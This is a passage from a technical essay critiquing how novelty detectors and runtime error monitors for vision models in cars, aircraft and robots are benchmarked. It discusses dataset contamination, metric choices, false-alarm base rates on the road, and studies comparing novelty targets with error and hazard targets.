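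The overlap is documented for some networks. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) did much of their testing with EVA02-L, a large image classifier. Its developers trained it on the labels of ImageNet-21K, a much larger relative of ImageNet-1K, before fine-tuning it on ImageNet-1K. SSB-hard's categories also come from ImageNet-21K, so EVA02-L had already trained on labelled classes that the benchmark counts as novel.

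There is indirect but fairly strong evidence that CLIP and similar models have already learned about many of the things used to test them as novel. Rozumnyi and colleagues built a test from 655 photographs of things outside ImageNet's thousand classes and identified the correct name of each thing. They then gave eight vision-language models a list of words for classes outside the thousand. For their best automatic list, a language model suggested 20 close relatives of every familiar class. With this list, the models missed 59% of the novel images on average, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. With the correct names instead, the average fell to 14%, and the best model missed only 6%. The detectors had failed because the automatic list lacked the right words. The models could already connect most of the pictures with their names, so they had presumably learned about the things, or about close relatives,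 in pretraining.

People have posted pictures of Onewheels for years, and a model that has learned from them may well separate the board and its rider from ordinary pedestrians. That helps the car whether or not anyone calls the board novel. But the benchmark score then estimates how well the detector handles things that appear on the web but not in the classifier's list of classes. It is much weaker evidence of how the detector will handle a machine that goes on sale next spring.

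Luo and colleagues tried to measure how far such recognition extends. They collected pictures for 560 concepts, including recent things, fictional things, culturally specific things and objects seen from odd angles, and tested 37 CLIP-style models released between 2021 and 2025. They counted a concept as recognised if the picture matched the concept's name more closely than 95% of unrelated pictures matched any name in the vocabulary. On the harder half of the pictures, recognition rates ranged from 0.5% to 59.6% across the models. Newer models were not reliably better. From 2024 to 2025 the average score on these pictures rose by one point, but scores fell in five of the seven categories.

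These figures probably make the models look worse than they are. Luo and colleagues chose the harder pictures because an early version of CLIP scored them as a poor match for their concept, and some came from web searches that may have returned the wrong images. The filter would tend to keep pictures that don't show their concept. Still, the spread between categories is wide, from 25% for fine-grained and texture concepts to 69% for synthetic and fictional ones, and an engineer can't assume that broad pretraining covers whatever turns up on a given road.

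### Familiar objects in the novel collections

A collection of novel images should contain nothing from the classes the classifier was trained on. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked this by examining 400 random photographs from each of the collections that researchers commonly used with ImageNet-1K. An object from one of the training classes appeared in 59.5% of the photographs from a collection of places and 57.0% of those from a collection of species.

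Some labels that counted as novel overlapped with ImageNet classes, as "hayfield" did with "hay". Other images counted as novel contained a familiar object, such as a plate beside a table knife or a zebra in a photograph labelled "striped".

Contamination of this kind penalises good classifiers. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a picture of a flying fox with oranges behind it. A strong network recognised the oranges, a familiar class, with high confidence, so the benchmark recorded a miss. A weaker network labelled the animal a squirrel monkey with low confidence, and the benchmark counted this as detecting novelty. When the researchers removed the contaminated pictures, the measured miss rates fell, in some cases by more than half. In the species collection, familiar objects appeared in over 85% of the images that counted as misses for one strong detector.

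Bitterwolf and colleagues made NINCO to solve this problem. They checked every candidate picture themselves and removed any that showed even part of a familiar object. SSB-hard, the other half of OpenOOD's near group, was not screened this way. The table lists the contamination that Bitterwolf and colleagues found alongside the miss rates that Rozumnyi and colleagues later measured with EVA02-L at a 5% false-alarm rate.

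| Novel collection | Pictures with a familiar object | Miss rate, best of 21 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% |
| NINCO | removed by hand | 16.9% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | removed by hand | 65.0% |

In the first four rows, the miss rate rises with contamination, so a collection may be "hard" partly because it contains familiar objects. The relation is looser among the collections outside OpenOOD. The places collection, for example, had the most contamination but a miss rate of only 25.3%.

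EVA02-L's AUROC of 0.927 on SSB-hard is also oddly high. A perfect detector that treats a picture as familiar whenever it shows a familiar object could do no better than chance on the contaminated 41.6%, so its AUROC would be 0.584 + 0.416 × 0.5, or about 0.79. EVA02-L must therefore have used something other than the presence of a familiar object. It may have recognised the ImageNet-21K categories it had trained on, given lower scores to objects in the background, or picked up differences in how people had collected the two sets of photographs, none of which would help a car notice a Onewheel. Rozumnyi and colleagues raise the possibility of such collection differences for imported collections in general.

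Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided importing pictures by looking for novelty inside ImageNet's own test images. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 and left 2,597 without a class. Annotators examined each of these using reverse image search and a language model's description. They found that 962 contained a familiar object and that 980 were too unclear to decide. The remaining 655 make up the benchmark. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet's original labellers had labelled "electric ray".

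Among ordinary image classifiers, the lowest miss rate on these pictures was 64.4%, again at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Most of the vision-language models did better with the language model's word list, but even the best of them missed about 51%. Neither figure estimates how often detectors miss novelty in general, because every picture was included after somebody mistook it for a familiar class. But both are good reason to worry about novel objects that look like familiar ones, such as a Onewheel rider seen close up.

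### Rankings, tuning and altered images

Zhang and colleagues found no method that performed best on every test, which makes the faults of any single test matter more. On the near group for CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.906 and ASH 0.753. On ImageNet-1K, ASH scored higher, at 0.782 against 0.711. The rankings also depend on the classifier. ASH was among the best methods on a conventional image network but did much worse on vision transformers, while a variant of the Mahalanobis distance improved.

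Even the choice of metric can change which benchmark looks harder. For EVA02-L, Rozumnyi and colleagues report best AUROCs of 0.842 on their own collection and 0.833 on IN1k-OOD, which suggests the two are about equally hard. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, however, the best detector missed 65.0% of the first and 48.2% of the second. AUROC averages over every threshold, including ones with false-alarm rates too high for use in a car.

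Each miss rate in the table above comes from whichever of 21 detectors did best on that collection, a choice that can only be made after seeing the results. The best detector for the iNaturalist plants was not the best for NINCO. Rozumnyi and colleagues state that they selected detectors this way, which is reasonable because they want to show that no detector does well on their images. An engineer has to choose one detector in advance and should expect higher miss rates.

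In some studies, researchers trained their detectors, or adjusted their settings, on the same novel images they used for the test. Zhang and colleagues list several. Even in the first version of OpenOOD, the classes of the novel training images overlapped with those of the novel test images, which turned the problem into ordinary classification. Version 1.5 removes the worst leak by setting aside separate tuning images whose categories don't appear in the test. However, these images still come from the same kind of source as one of the test collections, and engineers won't have a sample of the novel inputs their system will meet in operation to tune on.

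Zhang and colleagues also added images to the familiar set: photographs with blur, noise and other damage, artistic renderings, and newly collected pictures, all showing familiar classes. They count these as familiar because a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability on the near group fell from 0.76 to 0.61, and most other methods lost more than ten points, because the detectors flagged the added images as novel.

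A car's cameras constantly capture altered images. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. An alarm in such a case is wrong only if the classifier can still label the image correctly, and the benchmark doesn't take this into account. On the enlarged familiar set, the ordinary classifier labelled only 54% of the images correctly, down from 76% before the set was enlarged. Many of the alarms that the benchmark counts as false must therefore have been raised on images the classifier got wrong, where an alarm would have been useful.

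### Road scenes

Photographs of single objects differ greatly from what a car's camera records. *Novel Scenario Detection in Road Traffic Images* (Kratz, 2019), an early comparison, tested three autoencoder-based detectors on whole road scenes, with unseen weather and unseen landscape as the novelty. Two were reliable on simulated motorway images, which varied little, but all three did worse on frames from real driving videos. Familiar real scenes differ so much from one another that a change of weather is harder to detect.

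Later road benchmarks concentrate on objects. In Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan, a detector has to mark the pixels of a street scene that belong to something unfamiliar. Fishyscapes includes Cityscapes scenes with objects pasted in from a general photo collection, as well as real photographs of small items that other researchers had placed on the road. SegmentMeIfYouCan consists of real photographs, some chosen because they contain an out-of-place animal or vehicle and others because something is lying on the road. COOOL uses dashcam videos in which a system has to spot when the driver reacts, pick out the hazard and describe it. None of the three has more than a few hundred real test scenes or clips.

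Fishyscapes labels only which pixels are unfamiliar, so a strange object on the pavement counts the same as one in the lane. The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan comes closer to measuring danger, because anything on the road surface may be in the car's way, whether or not it is novel. COOOL comes closest, since its annotators marked hazards directly, but they marked what looked hazardous to a person watching the video. Whether a novel object is hazardous depends on what the particular automated car would have done, which the annotators could not record.

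Scoring by pixels also distorts results by giving large objects more weight than small ones. A cow that fills 50,000 pixels counts as much as 500 distant crates of 100 pixels each, although a distant crate may be the object that the car needs to notice early. In all these benchmarks, people also chose the scenes because they contained something unusual. A few hundred such scenes can show whether a detector notices strange objects on roads, but they contain too little uneventful driving to show how often it would raise a false alarm.

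### From photographs to hours of driving

In the OpenOOD test with SSB-hard, 49,000 of the 94,000 images are novel. AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on this share, because they use separate rates for the familiar and the novel images. This is convenient for comparing methods, but the probability that an alarm is correct does depend on the share.

A detector that caught 95% of novel images at a false-alarm rate of 5% would do better than Hu and colleagues did on either group. On the SSB-hard mix, it would raise 46,550 true alarms and 2,250 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be right.

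If the same detector ran in a car whose camera takes ten frames a second, an hour of driving would produce 36,000 frames, and a 5% false alarm rate would mean 1,800 false alarms. If a hazardous novelty appeared once in 10,000 hours and stayed in view for 50 frames, the detector would raise 18 million false alarms over those hours and about 47 true ones, all during the five seconds when the novelty was in view. Only about one alarm frame in 380,000 would be real, because novelty is much rarer on the road than among the photographs, even though the detector itself is unchanged.

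If anything, this calculation underestimates false alarms, because it assumes that everything else on the road is familiar. Real roads have plenty of harmless but unfamiliar objects, such as a Onewheel strapped to the roof of a van. A benchmark counts an alarm at such an object as correct, but it is a false alarm for a car that should simply drive past.

The car could reduce false alarms by waiting for several alarms in a row before braking. If frames were independent, the probability of three consecutive false alarms would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000, and the rate would fall from 1,800 false alarms an hour to about 4.5. Waiting would delay braking by a fifth of a second, and the car would still raise some 45,000 false alarms for each real hazard.

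But the frames aren't independent. If a half-hidden pedestrian sets off a false alarm, a tenth of a second later the pedestrian is still half hidden, the light is the same, and the network computes nearly the same representation. Suppose each false alarm is followed by another in the next frame nine times out of ten, with the overall rate still at 5%. The false alarms then come in about 180 bursts an hour, averaging ten frames each. Of these bursts, 146 last three frames or more, so the car would raise a false alarm about every 25 seconds. The nine-in-ten figure is invented. The real one has to come from continuous recordings, because a benchmark made of unrelated photographs contains no information about it.

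A detector's misses cluster when the camera keeps seeing the same misleading view. Suppose each encounter with a novel hazard lasts 50 frames, and a detector catches 95% of novel frames. It might miss two or three frames in every encounter, which would hardly matter. Or it might catch every frame in 95% of encounters and none in the rest, which would let the car drive into one hazard in twenty without warning. The benchmark score would be the same in both cases.

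Engineers could instead set a much stricter threshold, though the detector would then miss more novel inputs. The benchmark has too few images to measure the false alarm rate at such a threshold. At ten frames a second, its 45,000 familiar photographs correspond to 75 minutes of driving. A single false alarm among them amounts to 0.8 an hour, so the test can't distinguish a detector that raises one false alarm a day from one that raises one a year.

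### What a benchmark can establish

Benchmarks allow a fair comparison between detectors. Before OpenOOD, a reader could not tell whether a new method scored higher because it was better or because its inventors had picked easier pictures. With fixed collections and public code, anyone can repeat the test. Researchers have learned from these tests that training on altered images helps several detectors, and that progress has been slower on the near group than on the far group. Zhang and colleagues also timed the methods and found that some took orders of magnitude longer than others, which matters if the alarm must come early enough for the system to brake.

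Bad results are more informative than good ones. On ImageNet-1K, the plain Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554 on the near group, and a method called RankFeat scored 0.539 even on the far group. These results do not justify using either method in a car. However, they apply to a scoring method combined with a particular network. With EVA02-L, a refined version of the Mahalanobis distance had the lowest miss rate on NINCO, so the poor result with an older network is no reason to discard the underlying idea.

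Some of the most useful tests for ruling out detectors are also the simplest to run. Alongside the NINCO dataset, Bitterwolf and colleagues made a set of synthetic images that look nothing like photographs, partly to imitate what a failing camera might produce. They expected detectors to find these easy, but many struggled, and methods that did well on natural photographs were among the worst affected.

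## Tests against the system's own errors

The benchmarks described so far label every image as familiar or novel, regardless of which classifier the detector is guarding. Whether the classifier gets an image wrong is a separate question, and it matters more for the safety of pedestrians. Researchers can check this directly because they know the right answers for their test images.

### Novelty, error and hazard

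An input is novel if it differs from the training data. A model makes an error when its output is wrong, so a better model can get the same input right even though the input is just as novel. An error is hazardous only if it changes what the car does when the wrong action could hurt someone, which depends on the whole system and its surroundings.

A network trained in summer may label every car correctly on a street under fresh snow, even though the scene may be novel to it. The same network may fail to detect a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk, although that is a familiar sight. Labelling a parked lorry as a bus is an error, but a car using the network will steer round the vehicle either way.

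Suppose a system processes 1,000 inputs, of which 900 are familiar and 100 are novel. Some of the novel inputs are novel because of the weather or the camera, and others because they show new objects. The model misjudges 40 of the novel inputs and 45 of the familiar ones.

| | Misjudged | Judged correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Familiar | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 85 | 915 | 1,000 |

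If a model misjudges 40 of 100 novel inputs and 45 of 900 familiar ones, a detector that flags every novel input and nothing else scores an AUROC of 1 on a novelty benchmark. Measured against the model's errors, the same detector catches 40 and misses the 45 on familiar inputs, a miss rate of 53%. It also discards 60 correct outputs, a false-alarm rate of 6.6%. The model is eight times as likely to misjudge a novel input as a familiar one, but familiar inputs are so common that they still produce more than half of the errors.

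Many of the 85 errors will cause no danger. Suppose only ten would make the car do something dangerous. If eight of those ten are on novel inputs, the detector is more useful than the error count suggests, and if only one is, it is nearly useless. Readers can't tell from the table which is the case. Most researchers settle for counting errors because they only have to run the model on labelled images, whereas counting hazards would require a simulator or a real vehicle.

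### Three monitors on 79 test sets

An early study, *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021), tested three monitors, one at a time, on classifiers trained on German traffic signs and on CIFAR-10. The reconstruction monitor tries to rebuild the image. Outside-the-Box draws boxes around the internal representations of the training images and raises an alarm when a new representation falls outside them. ODIN rescales the classifier's output probabilities and raises an alarm when the highest is too low. After an alarm, the system discarded the classifier's label.

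The 79 test sets covered five kinds of threat: new classes, noise, severe sensor failures, changed conditions such as fog, and adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to fool the classifier. The table gives the results for new classes, where a false alarm is an alarm on a familiar image.

| Familiar images, novel images | Reconstruction | Outside-the-Box | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| German signs, Belgian signs | 50% false alarms, 49% missed | 61%, 11% | 99%, 0% |
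| CIFAR-10, German signs | 63%, 34% | 72%, 16% | 61%, 10% |
| German signs, CIFAR-10 | 56%, 37% | 79%, 9% | 100%, 2% |

When the novel signs were Belgian, the reconstruction monitor flagged 51% of them and 50% of the familiar signs, so it did about as well as random guessing.

Ferreira and colleagues summarised each monitor's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient. For a monitor with TP true alarms, FP false alarms, FN misses and TN correct silences, it is

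(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A monitor that is always right has a coefficient of 1, one that guesses has a coefficient of about 0, and one that is always wrong has a coefficient of −1. In the tests with new classes, the coefficient was between 0.01 and 0.23.

They also applied the coefficient to classifier and monitor together, on familiar images only. On German signs, the classifier scored 0.96 alone and between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor. On CIFAR-10, the score fell from 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.64. Some fall was likely, because the classifier was right about nearly all the familiar signs, so most alarms removed a correct label. But a fall this large means the monitors were discarding a large part of the classifier's correct labels.

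The classifier was LeNet, an old and simple design with about 100,000 parameters, and a weak network's features give a monitor little useful information. The thresholds probably hurt the results more. The researchers chose them using only familiar images, as an engineer would have to. But they set the reconstruction monitor's threshold at the average reconstruction error on the training images of each class, and roughly half of all familiar images can be expected to exceed an average. This made false-alarm rates of 50% to 63% almost inevitable. For ODIN, they set the threshold at the lowest confidence among the training images. That threshold should let nearly every familiar sign through, so a false-alarm rate of 99% suggests a fault in the set-up.

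Some of the other figures are also hard to interpret. The reconstruction monitor's false-alarm rate on familiar German signs was zero when the rest of the test set showed signs in heavy snow, and 93% when it showed signs in heavy fog. The weather in the other images cannot affect the monitor's result on a familiar one, so the monitor's settings or the choice of familiar images must have differed between the two tests.

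The study is therefore weak evidence about the best these monitors can do, but better evidence of what an engineer might get by setting up published methods without novel examples, since the original papers on two of the monitors give no method for choosing the threshold. The monitors were also slow. On a laptop processor, the classifier needed at most 7 milliseconds per image, while the monitors needed 25 to 222. The slowest could not keep up with a camera that takes ten frames a second.

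### What a perfect novelty detector would catch

A better threshold can't fix a detector that targets the wrong inputs. To measure how much the target matters, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, simulated a novelty detector that makes no mistakes. They paired each of three familiar image collections with nine novel ones: three with new classes, three with altered brightness, blur or coarse pixels, and three with adversarial inputs. Testing two networks on each pair gave 54 scenarios. Because they knew which images were novel, they could compute which of the networks' errors a perfect detector would catch.

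When the novelty consisted of new classes, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the errors in the median scenario. It caught a smaller share when the images were altered or adversarial. It never discarded a correct output for new classes, since a classifier cannot be right about a class it has no label for, but it discarded many correct outputs for altered and adversarial images.

A figure just below 93% may sound reassuring, but it depends on how many novel images the test contains. Let α again be the share of inputs that are novel, and let *e* be the classifier's error rate on familiar ones. If every novel input comes from a new class, the perfect detector catches a share

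α / (α + (1 − α)*e*)

of all errors. With *e* at 5% and half of the inputs novel, that is 95%. If one input in 1,000 is novel, it is 2%, because nearly all the errors are now on familiar inputs. The detector might still be worth having if the novel 2% were the dangerous ones, which a count of errors cannot settle.

The altered images also show how hard it is to define novelty. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps. At one step, accuracy had dropped by about 13%, but the network still labelled more than 80% of the pictures correctly. The network's errors on those pictures are clear, even though people could reasonably disagree about whether the pictures are novel.

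Guérin and colleagues then tested six real monitors against both targets. They report that the best novelty detector was "not always" the best at catching errors, but they do not count how often. In pairwise statistical comparisons over the 54 scenarios, the order of the monitors changed with the target. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching novelty. Part of its lead may come from raising more alarms, because it has no threshold to adjust, while the researchers gave the other five the threshold that best balanced catches against false alarms. The comparison shows that a novelty ranking can mislead someone who wants to catch errors, but not how often it will.

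The change of target also suggested an easy improvement, which is to fit the monitor only to training images that the trained network classifies correctly. Engineers usually fit it to all of them. One network in the study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to be outliers that stretched the boxes of Outside-the-Box. When the researchers fitted a simple version of the monitor without the misclassified images, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

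### Predicting a classifier's mistakes

Novelty detection is one of several fields that aim to catch a classifier's failures. Researchers in misclassification detection, for example, try to predict which familiar images the classifier will get wrong, and they have their own methods and tests. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compares methods from four such fields. The test images included tissue samples, wildlife photographs, pictures with 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity, and pictures from new classes.

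They criticise the usual novelty test because it rewards a detector for accepting familiar images that the classifier has mislabelled. Their main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve. To calculate it, researchers sort the test images by the monitor's confidence, accept only the share with the highest confidence, and record the error rate among the accepted images. They repeat this for every possible share and average the results. A lower average is better. If a classifier mislabels 8% of all images but only 1% of the half with the highest confidence, the monitor is ranking the images usefully.

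The simplest method, the maximum softmax probability, performed best overall. It raises alarms on ambiguous images of familiar things, such as the pedestrian wheeling a bicycle, and novelty benchmarks count these as false alarms. But a classifier that gives similar probabilities to "pedestrian" and "cyclist" is more likely to be wrong, so these alarms are reasonable when the aim is to catch errors, which makes the result less surprising.

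The risk-coverage measure counts a harmless confusion between two dog breeds the same as a dangerous error and, like AUROC, averages over thresholds that no engineer would use. Jaeger and colleagues accept that some applications will need a single operating point instead. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) supports their main finding, citing several recent studies in which methods tuned for novelty generally did worse at catching errors.

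Engineers need not choose between the two targets. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, give each image both a novelty score and a confidence score, and accept the classifier's label only if both pass their thresholds. They define precision as the share of accepted labels that are correct, and recall as the share of all familiar images that the system both accepts and labels correctly. For each pair of thresholds they combine these into the F1 score,

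2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and report the highest value that any pair achieves.

The result with two scores can never be worse than with one, because either threshold can be set low enough to let everything through, so the size of the gain is more informative. Li, Sha and colleagues found that adding a novelty score to the maximum softmax probability helped a good deal when the novel images were very different from the familiar ones, and very little when they were similar. Even the larger gain is optimistic, because they used the test labels to pick the best thresholds.

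### Finding a runway

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three kinds of monitor on an aircraft landing task, in which a network draws a box around the runway in the camera image so that software can work out the aircraft's position. The researchers counted an image as misjudged if the network missed the runway, drew a spurious box, or drew a box that did not match the real runway closely enough. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

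The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against a cone of normal approaches, for instance a distance of at most three nautical miles and a roll of at most ten degrees, and doesn't use the image. The novelty monitor measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in the image and raises an alarm if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images. The error monitor draws boxes around the network's internal outputs that accompanied correct detections in training, much as Outside-the-Box does, and rejects a detection whose outputs fall outside them.

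Dario and colleagues use the term "novelty monitor" only for software that examines the input alone. By this definition, the logit and distance scores described earlier are error monitors, because they use the network's internal values and can react when the network is uncertain as well as when the image is unusual.

The table gives the results on the ordinary test images. The first two columns of figures are shares of all 2,212 images, and the last column is calculated from them.

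| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs discarded | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Novelty | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Error | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The network misjudged about 447 images. The novelty monitor caught about 91 of these errors and discarded 332 correct outputs. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 85 errors, so on these images the monitor's alarms contained almost no information about errors. The error monitor caught nearly as many errors with fewer than half as many false alarms.

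Dario and colleagues point out that the three monitors complement one another, since together they caught 48% of the errors. But they also rejected 41% of all images, and random rejections at that rate would have caught 41% of the errors. An aircraft that used all three would lose its runway detection on the rejected images and still misjudge more than one in six of the rest. The researchers judge that monitors with such losses are not good enough for safety-critical use.

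The novelty monitor did much better when the researchers damaged the images. They applied five kinds of damage, each at three levels of severity. The table shows five of the 15 results, again as shares of all images.

| Damage | Error rate without a monitor | Novelty monitor: errors caught, correct outputs discarded | Error monitor: errors caught, correct outputs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, mild | 31.9% | 31.9%, 67.9% | 3.9%, 11.4% |
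| Noise, severe | 81.6% | 81.6%, 18.4% | 4.7%, 8.5% |
| Brightness, severe | 60.5% | 60.5%, 39.5% | 20.4%, 9.8% |
| Fog, severe | 29.3% | 28.1%, 66.6% | 8.0%, 9.0% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0%, 13.4% | 6.2%, 10.8% |

The novelty monitor caught every error on the noisy and very bright images by rejecting all or nearly all of those images. That is the right response to severe noise, where the network was wrong four times out of five. In severe fog, the network was still right about 71% of the images, but the monitor rejected 95%. Dario and colleagues defend this as a reasonable precaution because such conditions are rare. A further defence is that their operational design domain allows only clear daylight without fog, so an aircraft in fog should not be relying on the network anyway. The result on medium blur is more worrying, because the monitor missed most of the errors and its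 alarms were less accurate than random ones.

The error monitor did worst in severe noise. The network was wrong on 81.6% of outputs, and the monitor caught 4.7 percentage points of that error. Nearly two-thirds of its alarms fell on correct outputs, even though less than a fifth of outputs were correct. This is probably because the monitor examines only the boxes that the network draws, so it has nothing to reject when noise hides the runway so well that the network draws none. A simple rule that raises an alarm whenever an image taken inside the approach cone has no box might fix much of this, because the runway should be in view there.

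All these figures give every error the same weight. A slightly loose box around the runway at three miles counts the same as a missed runway just before touchdown, and the test does not show whether the aircraft would have gone off course.

### Missing a person

A monitor comes closer to detecting hazards if it targets the errors most likely to hurt someone. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) built a monitor that predicts when an object detector has missed a person. The detector, YOLOv8, draws a box around each object it finds in an image. They count an image as unsafe if YOLOv8 misses anyone in it, regardless of what else it detects correctly.

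The monitor compares YOLOv8's internal features with a description of the same image from DINO, a vision foundation model. Two small networks turn these into lists of 64 numbers, and the monitor measures the angle between the lists. The researchers trained the monitor on images where they knew whether YOLOv8 had missed anyone, adjusting it until safe images gave small angles and unsafe ones gave large angles. Two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the researchers hoped that an image strange enough to scramble either list would raise an alarm by default.

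The researchers set the threshold so that 5% of safe images in a validation set raised a false alarm. The table shows the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the images the monitor accepted. The last column gives the best result of four novelty detectors that they fitted only to safe images.

| Test images | No monitor | Missed-person monitor | Best novelty detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% | 65.5% |
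| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% | 15.4% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 34.1% |
| Handmade figures | 31.5% | 37.0% | 38.5% |
| Average of six unfamiliar styles | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

On ordinary photographs, the novelty detectors were barely better than chance at separating safe images from unsafe ones. Three of them had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.54, compared with 0.93 for the missed-person monitor. YOLOv8 was missing people who were small, crowded or half hidden, and a crowded scene is not novel. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because only their monitor learned from labelled failures. When they replaced the angle with an ordinary classifier trained on the same labels and features, the figure was still 83.7%, so the labels and the combination of two networks must account for most of the gain.

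The 84.5% also does not reflect how many images the monitor rejects. The test photographs contain 10,777 people, of whom YOLOv8 found about 6,930. Even if all of those were in accepted images and made up 84.5% of the people there, the accepted images contained at most about 8,200 people. So at least 24% of the people were in images that the monitor rejected. Those alarms may be justified, but a car that received them would have to slow down or stop very often, and a better object detector would be the real remedy. Running DINO alongside YOLOv8 also takes extra time, which the researchers have not yet measured.

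Performance was much worse on unfamiliar styles. Zimmermann and colleagues claim in their conclusion a figure of about 85% for novel images as well, but their results give an average of 34.2%. Even in the cartoons that the monitor accepted, YOLOv8 missed four out of five people, so the alarm by default often failed to sound. For cars, the results in rain, snow and fog matter more than those on cartoons. In those conditions, the monitor raised the share of people found by about five percentage points, compared with 20 on ordinary photographs.

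### Failures that nobody has labelled

The best defense of novelty detectors starts from the drop on unfamiliar images. A monitor that learns to predict errors needs examples of them, and nobody has examples of the errors that a machine not yet invented will cause. A novelty detector needs only familiar data, so on this view it should still be used alongside the error monitor, to cover errors the monitor could not have learned to predict.

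Some results support this reply. Novelty detectors beat the missed-person monitor on sketches and handmade figures, and the runway network's novelty monitor caught errors in noise that the error monitor missed. But the runway comparison is weaker support than it seems, because the error monitor there had never learned from labelled failures either. Its developers fitted it to correct detections, so its collapse in noise shows a weakness of one simple design, not of learning from failures.

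The reply is also about training monitors, whereas Guérin and colleagues are mainly concerned with testing them. All six of their monitors learned from ordinary training data, without examples of failure. The researchers needed labels only afterwards, to check which outputs were wrong. A shortage of labelled failures therefore doesn't justify continuing to test novelty detectors only on whether they detect novelty.

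Engineers can also cause failures deliberately. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, started with 4,110 photographs of German speed-limit signs and combined five levels of haze with five of blur to make 25 versions of each photograph. They ran a sign classifier on each version of the collection and labelled the version by the classifier's accuracy. The labels were "drive normally" (70% or more), "limit speed" (40% to 70%) and "stop or hand over" (below 40%). They then trained a second network to predict the label from a single image. It was correct 92% of the time, whereas always answering "drive normally" would have been correct 60% of the time.

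This monitor has the advantage that its alarm corresponds to a loss of accuracy and leads to a graded response. But Vardal and colleagues tested it on the same levels of haze and blur they had trained it on. They also shuffled the images before splitting them into training and test sets, so versions of the same photograph probably ended up in both. The result shows that a monitor can learn to recognise failures its designers thought of. Vardal and colleagues did not test theirs on a kind of damage missing from its training, which is the case the reply is about.

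The reply is right that labelled failures cannot be enough for that case, but it does not follow that novelty detectors fill the gap. They helped most when noise, glare or an unusual drawing style had changed the whole image. When Li, Sha and colleagues used novel classes that resembled the familiar ones, a novelty score added little to the classifier's own confidence. The Onewheel rider also resembles a familiar class, and a new kind of maintenance vehicle parked on the runway might too. The vehicle would hardly alter the brightness, saturation, entropy or edges of an image taken from two miles away, so the monitor that rejected every image with severe noise would probably accept this one.

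## Tests in simulators and on working robots

Researchers need closed-loop tests to learn what an aircraft would do after its network fails to find a vehicle on the runway, because labelled images can show only the failure. In these tests, they can count collisions, failed tasks and needless stops. Delay also matters, because the aircraft keeps moving while its computers work.

### What changes when the alarm acts

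An alarm on a moving robot affects the images its camera records next, unlike an alarm in a test on images recorded beforehand. A car that slows after an alarm records more frames of the strange object before reaching it. A drone that swerves may end up over streets that its training data barely covered, where it raises more alarms.

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that roboticists should judge the whole robot rather than each learned part separately. In one of their examples, if a city delivery drone's camera software misses an unfamiliar bird far away, probably nothing happens, but if it misses a nearby tree, the drone may crash. Two drones with the same miss rate can therefore crash at very different rates. The drone also has to respond to an alarm, either by landing or by flying on with less information, and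 landing on a busy road would add a new hazard.

Robots also cause some of the novelty they encounter. Suppose engineers fly the drone slowly and cautiously to collect data on how other aircraft behave around it. If the drone later flies aggressively, the other aircraft will react in ways the data don't contain, and its predictions may become dangerously wrong. A fixed set of images can't reproduce this effect.

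A detector reduces crashes when *h*(1 − *m*)*r* > *fc*. Images alone are not enough to estimate *r*, the probability that the fallback prevents a crash after a correct alarm, or *c*, the probability that a false alarm causes one. Researchers can estimate both in a simulator by running the same scenario twice, once with the monitor connected and once without. The fallback prevented any crash that happens only in the run without the monitor, and caused any that happens only in the run with it.

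### A robot arm that drops things

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, used nearly this design with a simulated robot arm. The arm had learned by trial and error to pick up a box from a table and carry it to a target position. Under its training conditions it succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes. The researchers then ran 100 episodes under each of five changes to those conditions. They counted an episode as dangerous if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

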